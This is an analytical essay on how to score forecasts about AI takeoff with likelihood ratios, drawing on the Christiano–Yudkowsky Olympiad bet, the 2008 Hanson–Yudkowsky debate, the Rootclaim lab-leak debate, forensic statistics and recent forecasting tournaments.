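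Yudkowsky objected instead that betting straight away was too ambitious. He preferred to start from each man's picture of the final days before takeoff and work backwards until they found something observable. He said they were still just drawing images of the future, so that somebody could come back in five years and see who sounded right. That is better than nothing, but the later reader can pick whichever details match.

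A list of questions from a third party would have avoided much of this. During the 2021 conversation Carl Shulman, another participant, pointed out that the two men could bet on the questions in Metaculus's AI tournament. If both had given probabilities for every question, neither could have chosen to bet only on the other's weakest forecasts, and they wouldn't have needed to stake any money.

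## Testing whether a likelihood ratio is guesswork

Christiano and Yudkowsky never worked through Metaculus's questions together, and Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged hardly any probabilities in 2008, so most likelihood ratios for those disputes rest on numbers that someone reconstructed afterwards. One guess divided by another looks like a real ratio, so finding out how much of it is guesswork takes deliberate checking.

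The simplest check is to replace each probability with the range of values that a fair reader could defend. Suppose an event has a probability of 40% to 60% under view A and 20% to 30% under view B. The likelihood ratio then runs from 40/30 (about 1.3) to 60/20 (3), so it favours A throughout. If B's range went up to 45%, the lowest ratio would be about 0.9, which slightly favours B. When the range of ratios includes 1, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either view.

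People can pass that test by choosing convenient ranges, so it helps to let each side supply the probability for its own view and check whether the ratio still favours the same view. The ratio for the Riemann hypothesis still favoured the same view, but it shrank when Yudkowsky's own figures replaced Christiano's guess.

If the two sides won't give numbers, independent judges can estimate both probabilities from the old texts without seeing each other's answers. If they agree on the ratio's direction but not its size, only the direction is usable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if they have all read the same accounts of who was right.

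Supporters of A who claim credit for an event should also be willing to say how large a penalty they would have accepted if it had not happened. If they would have explained its absence away, they were never committed to the probability they now quote.

### The Rootclaim debate

Rootclaim is a project that applies Bayes' rule to disputed public questions. Its founder, Saar Wilf, had concluded that COVID-19 probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and staked $100,000 on a debate about it. Peter Miller accepted the challenge and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals (zoonosis) at the city's Huanan Seafood Market. After about 15 hours of argument, both judges, Eric Stansifer and Will Van Treuren, ruled for Miller.

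Alexander (2024), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, compared the calculations of the two debaters and the two judges with his own and with one by Daniel Filan, who had also watched. The starting odds below already allow for the outbreak having begun in Wuhan. Dividing the final odds by the starting odds gives the likelihood ratio for everything else:

| | Starting odds for a lab leak | Ratio for the first known cases being at the market | Ratio for all the evidence | Final odds |
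|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4.4 to 1 | 4,000 for zoonosis | 2 × 10²¹ for zoonosis | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for zoonosis |
| Wilf | 80 to 1 | 2 for zoonosis | 6.7 for a lab leak | 530 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Stansifer | 128 to 1 | 2,000 for zoonosis | 167,000 for zoonosis | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Van Treuren | 165 to 1 | 1,000 for zoonosis | 47,000 for zoonosis | 285 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 | 500 for zoonosis | 270 for zoonosis | 17 to 1 for zoonosis |
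| Filan | 5 to 1 | 330 for zoonosis | 130 for zoonosis | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |

The final odds span 23 orders of magnitude, but this overstates the disagreement because Miller was joking. Alexander apologised for not making this clear in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one to show what happens when nobody allows for human error, and Miller had answered with something sillier. Without Miller, Alexander put the span at about seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50 among the four people who weren't debating, but the figures in the table give nearly six orders of magnitude and a factor of 77.

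The neutral readers' likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 1,300, much more than their final odds do. The two judges began with the highest odds on a lab leak but found the evidence against it far stronger than Alexander and Filan did, so the differences partly cancelled. This may be chance, but people who already have a conclusion in mind can easily adjust their inputs until the calculation produces it. Van Treuren said he was relieved when his calculation matched his intuition.

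All four neutral readers thought the evidence favoured zoonosis, so the ratio's direction holds up across independent judges, though its size doesn't. The direction doesn't hold up when each side supplies its own numbers. Most of the disagreement comes from one item, the first known cases at the market. Rootclaim complained that the case for zoonosis depends entirely on the market, and arithmetically this is right. If that item had a ratio of 1, all four neutral readers would favour a lab leak, by anything from 1.5 to 1 for Stansifer to 30 to 1 for Alexander. Anyone who adds up evidence about takeoff should also remove the largest item to see whether the favoured view changes.

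Miller had argued that a leaked virus could surface anywhere in Wuhan, and that only about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market. Wilf answered that a likelihood ratio also needs the chance of an outbreak starting at the market under zoonosis. He put that chance below 3%, which would already reduce the ratio from 10,000 to 300. He also thought an outbreak was much more likely to be noticed in a crowded market than in an average place. He put the chance of that happening after a leak at 1% or more, which would reduce the ratio to 3. Alexander disagreed with the 3%, pointing out that scientists had been warning about wet markets since 2004.

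Wilf complained more broadly that extreme odds are rarely believable outside well-understood subjects. A DNA test may have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a random innocent person, but laboratories mix up samples far more often than that. He had therefore moderated his own numbers. He said he could have given a one-in-a-million chance that natural evolution produced an unusual feature of the virus, its furin cleavage site, but he used one in 20. He believed the judges then compared his moderated figure with Miller's unmoderated one, though both judges denied that their verdicts depended on the calculations.

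Probabilities that a reader reconstructs for takeoff views need the same allowance for error on both sides. Suppose one view seems to imply a 5% chance of an event and the other 0.1%, for a ratio of 50. If there is a 1% chance that the reader has misunderstood the second view, and it really implied a 50% chance, its probability rises to 0.6% and the ratio falls to about 8. A probability that a forecaster actually stated should get no such allowance. No standard allowance is safe, either. Alexander imagines a hundred far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone who gives each of them 1% out of humility is left with only a 37% chance of a sunrise.

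Alexander admired Rootclaim's ambition but concluded that its method doesn't work, because there is too much evidence and it is too hard to quantify. He suggested that Wilf train five people, have them analyse the same questions independently, and see whether they get similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would convince a wide audience. The debate didn't change his mind, and others have kept arguing about the calculations. Weissman goes through Alexander's Bayesian argument line by line in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* to show where he thinks it fails.

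A likelihood ratio of only 16 would move someone from 80% confidence in one view to 80% confidence in its rival. If four attentive people can differ by a factor of 77 after watching the same debate, a reconstructed ratio of 3 for some event in AI could easily favour the wrong view.

### One number or a range

Forensic scientists have argued about this more formally. Many of them report a likelihood ratio to the court, such as how much more probable the glass fragments on a suspect's clothes are if they came from the broken window than if they came from another. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) objected that Bayesian theory doesn't support substituting the expert's ratio for the juror's own. Under Bayes' rule, jurors multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. The expert's ratio depends on the expert's choice of data, models and alternative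 explanations.

Lund and Iyer therefore wanted experts to report the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions allow. In the glass example, textbook authors had assumed that measurements from a single window follow a bell curve with a known spread. Lund and Iyer took 49 measurements from one window and average readings from 2,269 other pieces of glass, and tried various distributions that fitted these data about as well as a standard statistical test requires. The ratio changed substantially with the choice of distribution. They call assumptions arranged from loose to strict a "lattice", and the resulting ranges of ratios an "uncertainty pyramid".

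Their fingerprint example is closer to the problem with takeoff. They simulated 10,000 fingers and used software to score how similar pairs of prints were. In 100,000 comparisons between different fingers, no pair scored above 36. A score of 37 is obviously evidence that two prints match, but calculating its likelihood ratio requires the probability of a 37 from different fingers, which never occurred in the data. The ratio therefore depends on how the analyst extrapolates from lower scores. Nobody has observed a completed takeoff, so many of the probabilities in that debate are also extrapolations.

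Lund and Iyer also insist that analysts choose their standard for a reasonable model before they see which ratios it allows. Someone reconstructing a takeoff view should likewise set the range of each probability before calculating the ratio, because it is tempting to narrow a range after seeing that it lets the ratio cross 1.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, defended the single number. They called the criticism a straw man, arguing that nobody had told jurors to adopt an expert's ratio and that courts already let lawyers question how the expert arrived at it. In their view, a ratio describes what one person knows, so it has no "true value" from which an estimate could deviate, and the expert's duty is to give the best assessment available and explain its basis. They agreed that testing how much the answer depends on the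 assumptions is good, but said that forensic scientists already do this. They worried that demanding more would encourage experts to abandon likelihood ratios for flat statements that two samples match, which hide the same judgements.

The claim that nobody recommends borrowing an expert's ratio is hard to accept. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, quote advice from 1992 that the expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Bernard Robertson, who co-wrote that advice, also signed the 2018 reply.

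Lund and Iyer recommend that the listener treat the expert's figure as new evidence. The listener should ask how likely this expert would be to report such a figure if each hypothesis were true. Suppose a commentator says events favour the discontinuous view by 10 to 1. If commentators like this one would say so 30% of the time when the view is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a listener should multiply the odds on that view by 1.5. To estimate those percentages, the listener needs to know how the expert has performed on cases with known answers. Nobody seems to have run such a test on people who reconstruct takeoff forecasts, but it wouldn't be difficult. One could give them old arguments with the stated probabilities deleted and see how close their reconstructions come to the deleted figures.

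Both camps want experts to explore their assumptions, so they agree more than the tone of their papers suggests. But the case for reporting a range is much stronger for takeoff than for DNA evidence. Gittelson and colleagues say that evaluating evidence is "generally about order of magnitude", and a DNA ratio in the millions would still be very large after a tenfold error. Almost all the ratios calculated for Christiano, Yudkowsky and their critics are below 10, so if one were ten times too high, the evidence would actually favour the other view.

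### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. People still cite the debate as evidence of which man understood AI better. Two of their disagreements have since had at least partial outcomes.

One disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky concerned CYC, a database of common sense that Douglas Lenat and his colleagues had been building by hand since the 1980s. Lenat thought that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and Hanson found this plausible. Hanson argued that because CYC is more structured than ordinary prose, AI able to use it "should be feasible well before" AI able to use random human writings. Yudkowsky thought CYC was nowhere near intelligence. Large language models later learned from huge quantities of ordinary text without needing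 CYC.

The other disagreement was about whether a small team could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, as Yudkowsky thought might happen. So far no team has. Large, expensive organisations build the leading systems, and their rivals aren't far behind.

Neither man gave a probability for either outcome. The ranges in this table are only illustrative, and the combined figure assumes that the two events are independent under each view:

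| What happened | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learned from ordinary writing before it made much use of CYC | 30–70% | 5–25% | 1.2 to 14 for Yudkowsky |
| No small team suddenly pulled ahead | 20–70% | 70–95% | 1 to 4.75 for Hanson |
| Both | | | From 4 for Hanson to 14 for Yudkowsky |

The combined ratio is most extreme when every number is set in favour of the same side. It favours Hanson most, by about 4 (4.75/1.2), if the CYC result favours Yudkowsky by only 1.2 and the missing small team favours Hanson by 4.75. It favours Yudkowsky most if the CYC result favours him by 14 and the missing small team favours neither man. The combined ratio could therefore favour either man.

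On CYC alone, the range stays just above 1. Kent's scale would give "should be feasible" a probability of 63% to 87%, which leaves up to 37% for Hanson being wrong. At 37%, the lowest ratio would be 0.8, so the evidence could favour either view. Yudkowsky's figures are open to doubt too. He rejected CYC because he thought it lacked the right machinery, but that isn't a prediction that a machine could learn from raw text. A stubborn defender of Hanson could even dispute the event, because CYC's software was already drawing conclusions from the database in 2008.

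The range for the small team is wide because Yudkowsky gave no date. If he expected a sudden jump by the early 2020s, he should have given a low probability to what happened. If he thought the jump might well come in the 2040s, he could have given 70% to seeing nothing yet. Hanson's probability may belong near the top of his range. He apparently put the chance of a sudden, disastrous AI takeover at under 1%. A small team could pull ahead without a disaster, but that figure gives no reason to think he considered that likely. If Hanson gave 95% to what happened, the ratio would favour him by at least 1.36.

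The opposite-outcome test can also show that the prediction being scored changes with the evidence. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Christiano wrote that GPT-3, which he thought a small team had built, was still very far from taking over the world. So Yudkowsky got no credit for a small team's success. That is fair if the prediction was about taking over the world. But then the growth of AI companies since GPT-3 shouldn't count heavily against him either, because a large team that builds an ordinary product is no closer to that event. Whoever scores the debate has to choose between "small teams lead the field" and "a small team overtakes the world" and apply the same choice to both men.

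Christiano and Habryka disagreed even about what overtaking the world means. Christiano thought of it in terms of economic output, and said the open question had become whether a $10 trillion company could explosively grow to $300 trillion. Habryka objected that an AI could wipe out most of humanity with a cheap biological weapon, which wouldn't look like growth.

People who have reread the debate lean slightly towards Yudkowsky. Zack Davis considered Hanson's prediction about CYC clearly falsified. Daniel Kokotajlo thought Hanson had also been wrong to expect many subcontractors to assemble AI from specialised modules, like a fighter jet. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had the better argument about general methods, and that Yudkowsky's 2008 view was better overall. But he didn't think Yudkowsky's advantage was unambiguous, partly because AI seemed to be taking longer to get from mediocre to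 excellent human performance than Yudkowsky had predicted. The post's author disagreed with Hanson on more points than with Yudkowsky, but would still have resolved the whole question as "ambiguous". These readers were answering one another in public, so their judgements aren't independent.

The result also depends on which evidence goes in the table. Hanson had surveyed researchers about how far their fields had come towards human ability, and derived a forecast of roughly 300 years. One researcher, Melanie Mitchell, had reported 5% progress in 20 years on reasoning by analogy. In 2022, Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the type Mitchell used, and it got only one wrong. Adding Hanson's forecast to the table would help Yudkowsky's case, while adding AI's slow climb from mediocre to excellent performance would help Hanson's.

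### Whether rough ratios are worth calculating

The ranges in the table were illustrative, so figures calculated from them are nearly worthless for naming a winner. Taking the middle of each range gives a total of 1.8 to 1 for Yudkowsky, and about five in six of the possible combinations of values within the ranges favour him. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the second also assumes that every value in a range is equally likely, which nobody has any reason to believe. The main danger of rough ratios is that they make an opinion, such as "I think Yudkowsky came out slightly ahead", sound like a measurement.

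Van Treuren made a similar criticism of the Bayesian calculations in the COVID debate, including his own. He wrote, "I think they maximize legibility, not objectivity", and added that they tend to hide intuition in the choice of what data to include. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning before offering a calculation. He wasn't convinced the method was appropriate, but thought it only fair to attempt it after criticising Rootclaim's calculation.

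Writing the likelihood ratios down is still useful, because it shows which evidence matters most to the result. Before Alexander put the six calculations side by side, two people could have argued for hours about the virus's genome without noticing that the market evidence determined the result for all the neutral readers. He thinks the best defence of Rootclaim is that ordinary reasoning may be just as inconsistent, but the inconsistency is harder to see. If two people are each 99% sure of opposite conclusions, their odds already differ by a factor of almost 10,000.

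In the 2022 dispute over track records, people disagreed about whether to reason in this way at all. One participant defended informal updating, giving the example of asking how surprised you would have been if CYC had turned out to matter more than machine learning, and in how many possible worlds you would expect that. The participant argued that almost everything people know comes from comparing ideas with past experience, so someone who trusted only predictions registered in advance would have to discard most of it. This is a good argument for making small updates in private, but a weaker one for giving someone public credit, because, as Davis warned, such judgements are too subjective.

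The post's author replied to a similar defence by saying that informal predictions are "massively easier to cherry-pick, fudge, omit, or re-define" than proper forecasts. Adam Shimi, another participant, thought that demanding a precise forecast could be misleading. If someone's beliefs are too complicated to turn into a distribution, naming one number is like presenting one of an equation's many solutions as the only one. The author answered that refusing to give a distribution is "the real epistemic sin", and that an uncertain forecaster should give a wider one.

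A range partly answers each complaint, because it allows for more than one answer but still rules some out. On the illustrative figures, for example, it would be wrong to say that CYC favours Yudkowsky by 100 to 1 or that it favours Hanson. A range can also show which missing fact would matter most. If documents from before the first large language models showed that Yudkowsky gave at least a 50% chance to AI learning from ordinary writing first, and that Hanson gave it at most 10%, that item would favour Yudkowsky by at least 5 to 1. This is slightly more than Hanson could gain from the absence of a small team, so the total would then favour Yudkowsky across its whole range.

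## Deciding whether the credit belongs to the forecaster or the view

Documents that established exactly what Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 would settle who forecast better on those two questions, but not whose theory of AI was right, because people can forecast well for reasons unrelated to their theories. The Olympiad bet illustrates the difference, since both probabilities are on record. Yudkowsky's 16% beat Christiano's 8% by a factor of exactly 2, but that ratio compares only the two forecasts. The conclusions that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster and that AI will take off suddenly each need their own likelihood ratio, and there is no reason to expect either ratio to be 2.

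### When the forecast is mostly a guess

Christiano took the factor of 2 from a "mixture of experts", in which a reader divides their trust among several forecasters and shifts it towards those who gave the outcome a higher probability. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky and Christiano equally puts the probability of an AI winning gold at 12%, the average of Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8%. When an AI wins gold, the reader multiplies Yudkowsky's share of the trust by 16/12 and Christiano's by 8/12.

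The commenter who objected to this would have moved the odds by a factor of only 1.05 towards Yudkowsky for a gold, and 1.005 towards Christiano for no gold. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave two reasons for moving less than the formula implies. The first is that readers have other evidence about both men, which isn't independent of the bet. The second is that the bet compares a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model of AI is right.

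A simple calculation can allow for this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two figures reflect what each man's worldview implies about the Olympiad. Otherwise the gap between them is noise, and both worldviews imply the shared guess of 12%. The probabilities that the worldviews gave to a gold medal are then

Yudkowsky: 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 12% = 12.8%

Christiano: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 12% = 11.2%

and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.14, or about a fifth of a bit. Other weights give other ratios:

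| Weight on the stated figures | Yudkowsky's worldview | Christiano's worldview | Ratio for Yudkowsky if gold | Ratio for Christiano if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 8% | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 14% | 10% | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| 7% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 1.05 | 1.006 |

The commenter's two numbers nearly match the last row, so they are consistent with each other. They imply that the forecasts were about 93% noise as evidence about the worldviews. That seems a little too high, but nobody has a good way to measure the weight.

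Putting more effort into a forecast doesn't necessarily make its result stronger evidence about the forecaster's view of takeoff. Christiano settled on 8% for a gold medal after studying old Olympiad papers and medal thresholds. The research improved his forecast, but someone with no opinion about takeoff could have done it and reached the same number. Careful forecasters tend to rely on the details of the question, which leaves less room for their general theories to affect the answer.

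Christiano thought that losing to Yudkowsky would also be some evidence that his own error bars were too narrow in general, since he believed he understood the near future well enough to be surprised by a gold medal. That would be a criticism of his forecasting, and it would be just as fair if takeoff turned out to be perfectly smooth.

### When each forecaster partly believes both views

A different problem makes the ratio between the two men's forecasts too small. Christiano defends the continuous view, but he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%. His 8% for a gold medal is therefore a weighted average of the probability he would give if takeoff is fast and the one he would give if it isn't. Yudkowsky's 16% is also a weighted average, presumably with much more weight on a fast takeoff. The two averages will be closer together than the probabilities of a gold medal under each hypothesis.

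Suppose that Yudkowsky gave a fast takeoff 90%, which is an illustrative figure, and that the two men differed on nothing else. They would then agree on the probability of a gold medal if takeoff is fast, f, and on its probability if takeoff isn't fast, s:

0.3f + 0.7s = 8%

0.9f + 0.1s = 16%

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.6f − 0.6s = 8%, so f is 13.3 points higher than s. Substituting this into either line gives f = 17.3% and s = 4%. The likelihood ratio between the hypotheses is therefore 4.3, or 2.1 bits, more than twice the 1 bit between the two forecasters. A reader who began at even odds would move to 81% for a fast takeoff, rather than the 67% they would reach by using the forecasters' ratio.

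The result depends on the invented 90%:

| Yudkowsky's probability of a fast takeoff | Gold if fast | Gold if not fast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 4.6% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 17.3% | 4% | 4.3 |
| 80% | 19.2% | 3.2% | 6 |
| 70% | 22% | 2% | 11 |

The ratio grows as the two men's beliefs about takeoff get closer, because if they disagree less about takeoff and still differ by 8 points on the medal, takeoff must have a larger effect on the chance of a medal. Below 60% the equations have no solution, because s would have to be negative.

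The ratio also depends on the definition of a fast takeoff. Christiano gave only 10% to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes. Using 15% for him and keeping 90% for Yudkowsky lowers the ratio from 4.3 to 2.7.

The assumption that the men differed on nothing else is hard to believe. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. They could have disagreed about how hard Olympiad problems are for machines, or how many companies would try to solve them, without disagreeing about takeoff. They may also have disagreed about how soon powerful AI will arrive. After the bet, one commenter admitted losing track of which models had produced the disagreement, and recalled that people used to confuse slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. Someone who expected rapid but smooth progress would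 have given a gold medal a high probability.

Christiano's numbers support the same conclusion. His planned move from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff implied that a gold medal had a probability of about 13% if takeoff is hard and 6% if it isn't. If Yudkowsky had accepted both figures, he would have given a gold medal 12.6% at 90% confidence in a hard takeoff, and less than 16% even if he were certain of one. So unless Christiano's tentative numbers were far off, part of the gap between the two forecasts came from something other than their views on takeoff.

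Other people's forecasts also make it hard to credit the discontinuous view for Yudkowsky's forecast. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet, probably "for different reasons than him", and thought most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. If half the people who hold a continuous view would have said 8% and the other half 20%, the view's overall probability for the medal was 14%, and Yudkowsky's 16% is only 1.14 times as high.

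The corrections for noise and for mixed beliefs can be combined. Applying the same pair of equations to the 12.8% and 11.2% from the noise calculation gives 13.1% if takeoff is fast and 10.4% if it isn't, for a ratio of 1.26, or a third of a bit. This still assumes that whatever isn't noise comes from a disagreement about takeoff. On these assumptions, correcting for noise lowers the ratio much more than correcting for mixed beliefs raises it.

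### From a good forecaster to a good theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* mentions a 1990 argument by Kahn, Landsberg and Stockman that a successful prediction is evidence that a scientist is talented, and that talented scientists are more likely to endorse good theories. By this argument, Yudkowsky's win could indirectly support his view of takeoff even if that view had no influence on his 16%.

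How much evidence of Yudkowsky's talent supports his view depends on how often talented forecasters are right about takeoff. Suppose they choose the right view 60% of the time and ordinary forecasters 50%. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky equally likely to be either should give his view a probability of 55%. If the gold medal doubles the odds that he is talented, the probability that he is talented rises from 50% to 67%, but the probability of his view rises only to 56.7%. If talented forecasters were instead right about takeoff 90% of the time, the probability of his view would rise from 70% to 77%. If talent at forecasting the next few years didn't help with takeoff, that probability wouldn't change.

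No takeoff has happened, so nobody can directly measure how well forecasters predict one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that forecasters may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI will pass 90% on a given test, but poorly calibrated on distant and vague ones. It cites a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala couldn't distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. The paper also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

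### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test so far of whether accurate short-run forecasters tend to hold particular long-run beliefs is the 2022 tournament that preceded the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. They explained their forecasts, read one another's reasons and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants earned bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting what others would say.

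The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. AI was the risk they disagreed about most, and few of them changed their minds in four months of discussion.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, with the resulting ratio:

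| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 for the experts, or 6 bits, but this far overstates the evidence because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all four results. The Olympiad alone still favours the experts by 1.9 bits. Christiano's 8% forecast scored one bit worse than Yudkowsky's, but on roughly the same event it would have scored 1.8 bits better than the superforecasters'.

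These results aren't enough to award the points to the people who worry about AI, because the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The hydrogen forecast counts against a general rule of trusting experts over superforecasters, but not against the AI researchers, because different experts specialise in AI and in climate.

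The institute also compared how accurately each participant forecast 2022 to 2025 with their beliefs about long-run risk, such as whether they expect a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One explanation is that skill at short-run forecasting doesn't help with the long run. Another is that the short-run questions couldn't separate the two sides. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* says that participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its risks. When people with opposite long-run beliefs give similar short-run forecasts, the likelihood ratios between them are close to 1, so accuracy can't favour either side. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters easily beat educated members of the public but failed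 to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Christiano and Yudkowsky both said they would extrapolate trends where they could, so they might have tied on these questions too.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and who do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. That may be right, but an honest believer in a sudden takeoff would also forecast this way. Yudkowsky, for example, expects an ordinary economy until the world ends, so his short-run forecasts should look ordinary and his long-run ones extreme. We can't use the pattern to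 choose between the two explanations without knowing how often each would produce it.

The sample has problems too. In the comments on the 2023 announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including that AI could end the world. Another reader noted that 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The beliefs of the tournament's experts may therefore reflect who signed up and stayed as much as expert knowledge.

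The long-run numbers are noisy. In a related survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested it on them. Errors in either set of numbers would push a correlation between the two towards zero.

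### A second test with 421 forecasters

A survey of forecasts for 2025 avoided one of these weaknesses by focusing on AI. At the start of that year, 421 people predicted scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, along with AI companies' revenue and several other outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* divides the forecasters by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them expected this by 2030.

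Those who expected it by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people with later dates, on a scale where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). So although the groups had made different predictions, a year of rapid progress didn't show which group's long-run expectations to trust.

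Epoch AI suggests that the link is so weak because people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that general AI is decades away, while Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, had a median date of around 2031. One crucial difference is how much each thinks benchmarks measure progress towards general AI. Even if both men had accurately predicted a high score, it wouldn't settle that disagreement.

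Cotra, who took part in the 2021 discussions with Christiano and Yudkowsky, came third out of the 421. That is good evidence that she forecasts AI benchmarks well, and a good reason to listen to her next benchmark forecast. To count it as support for her view of takeoff, we would need evidence that people who do well in such surveys are also right about takeoff. Neither study compared accuracy with takeoff views.

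The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1 and a no would favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1. This question will distinguish the two groups much more sharply than most of the first 38 did. But general intelligence could arrive by 2030 along a smooth trend or in a sudden jump, so a yes would not by itself show which view of takeoff deserves the credit.
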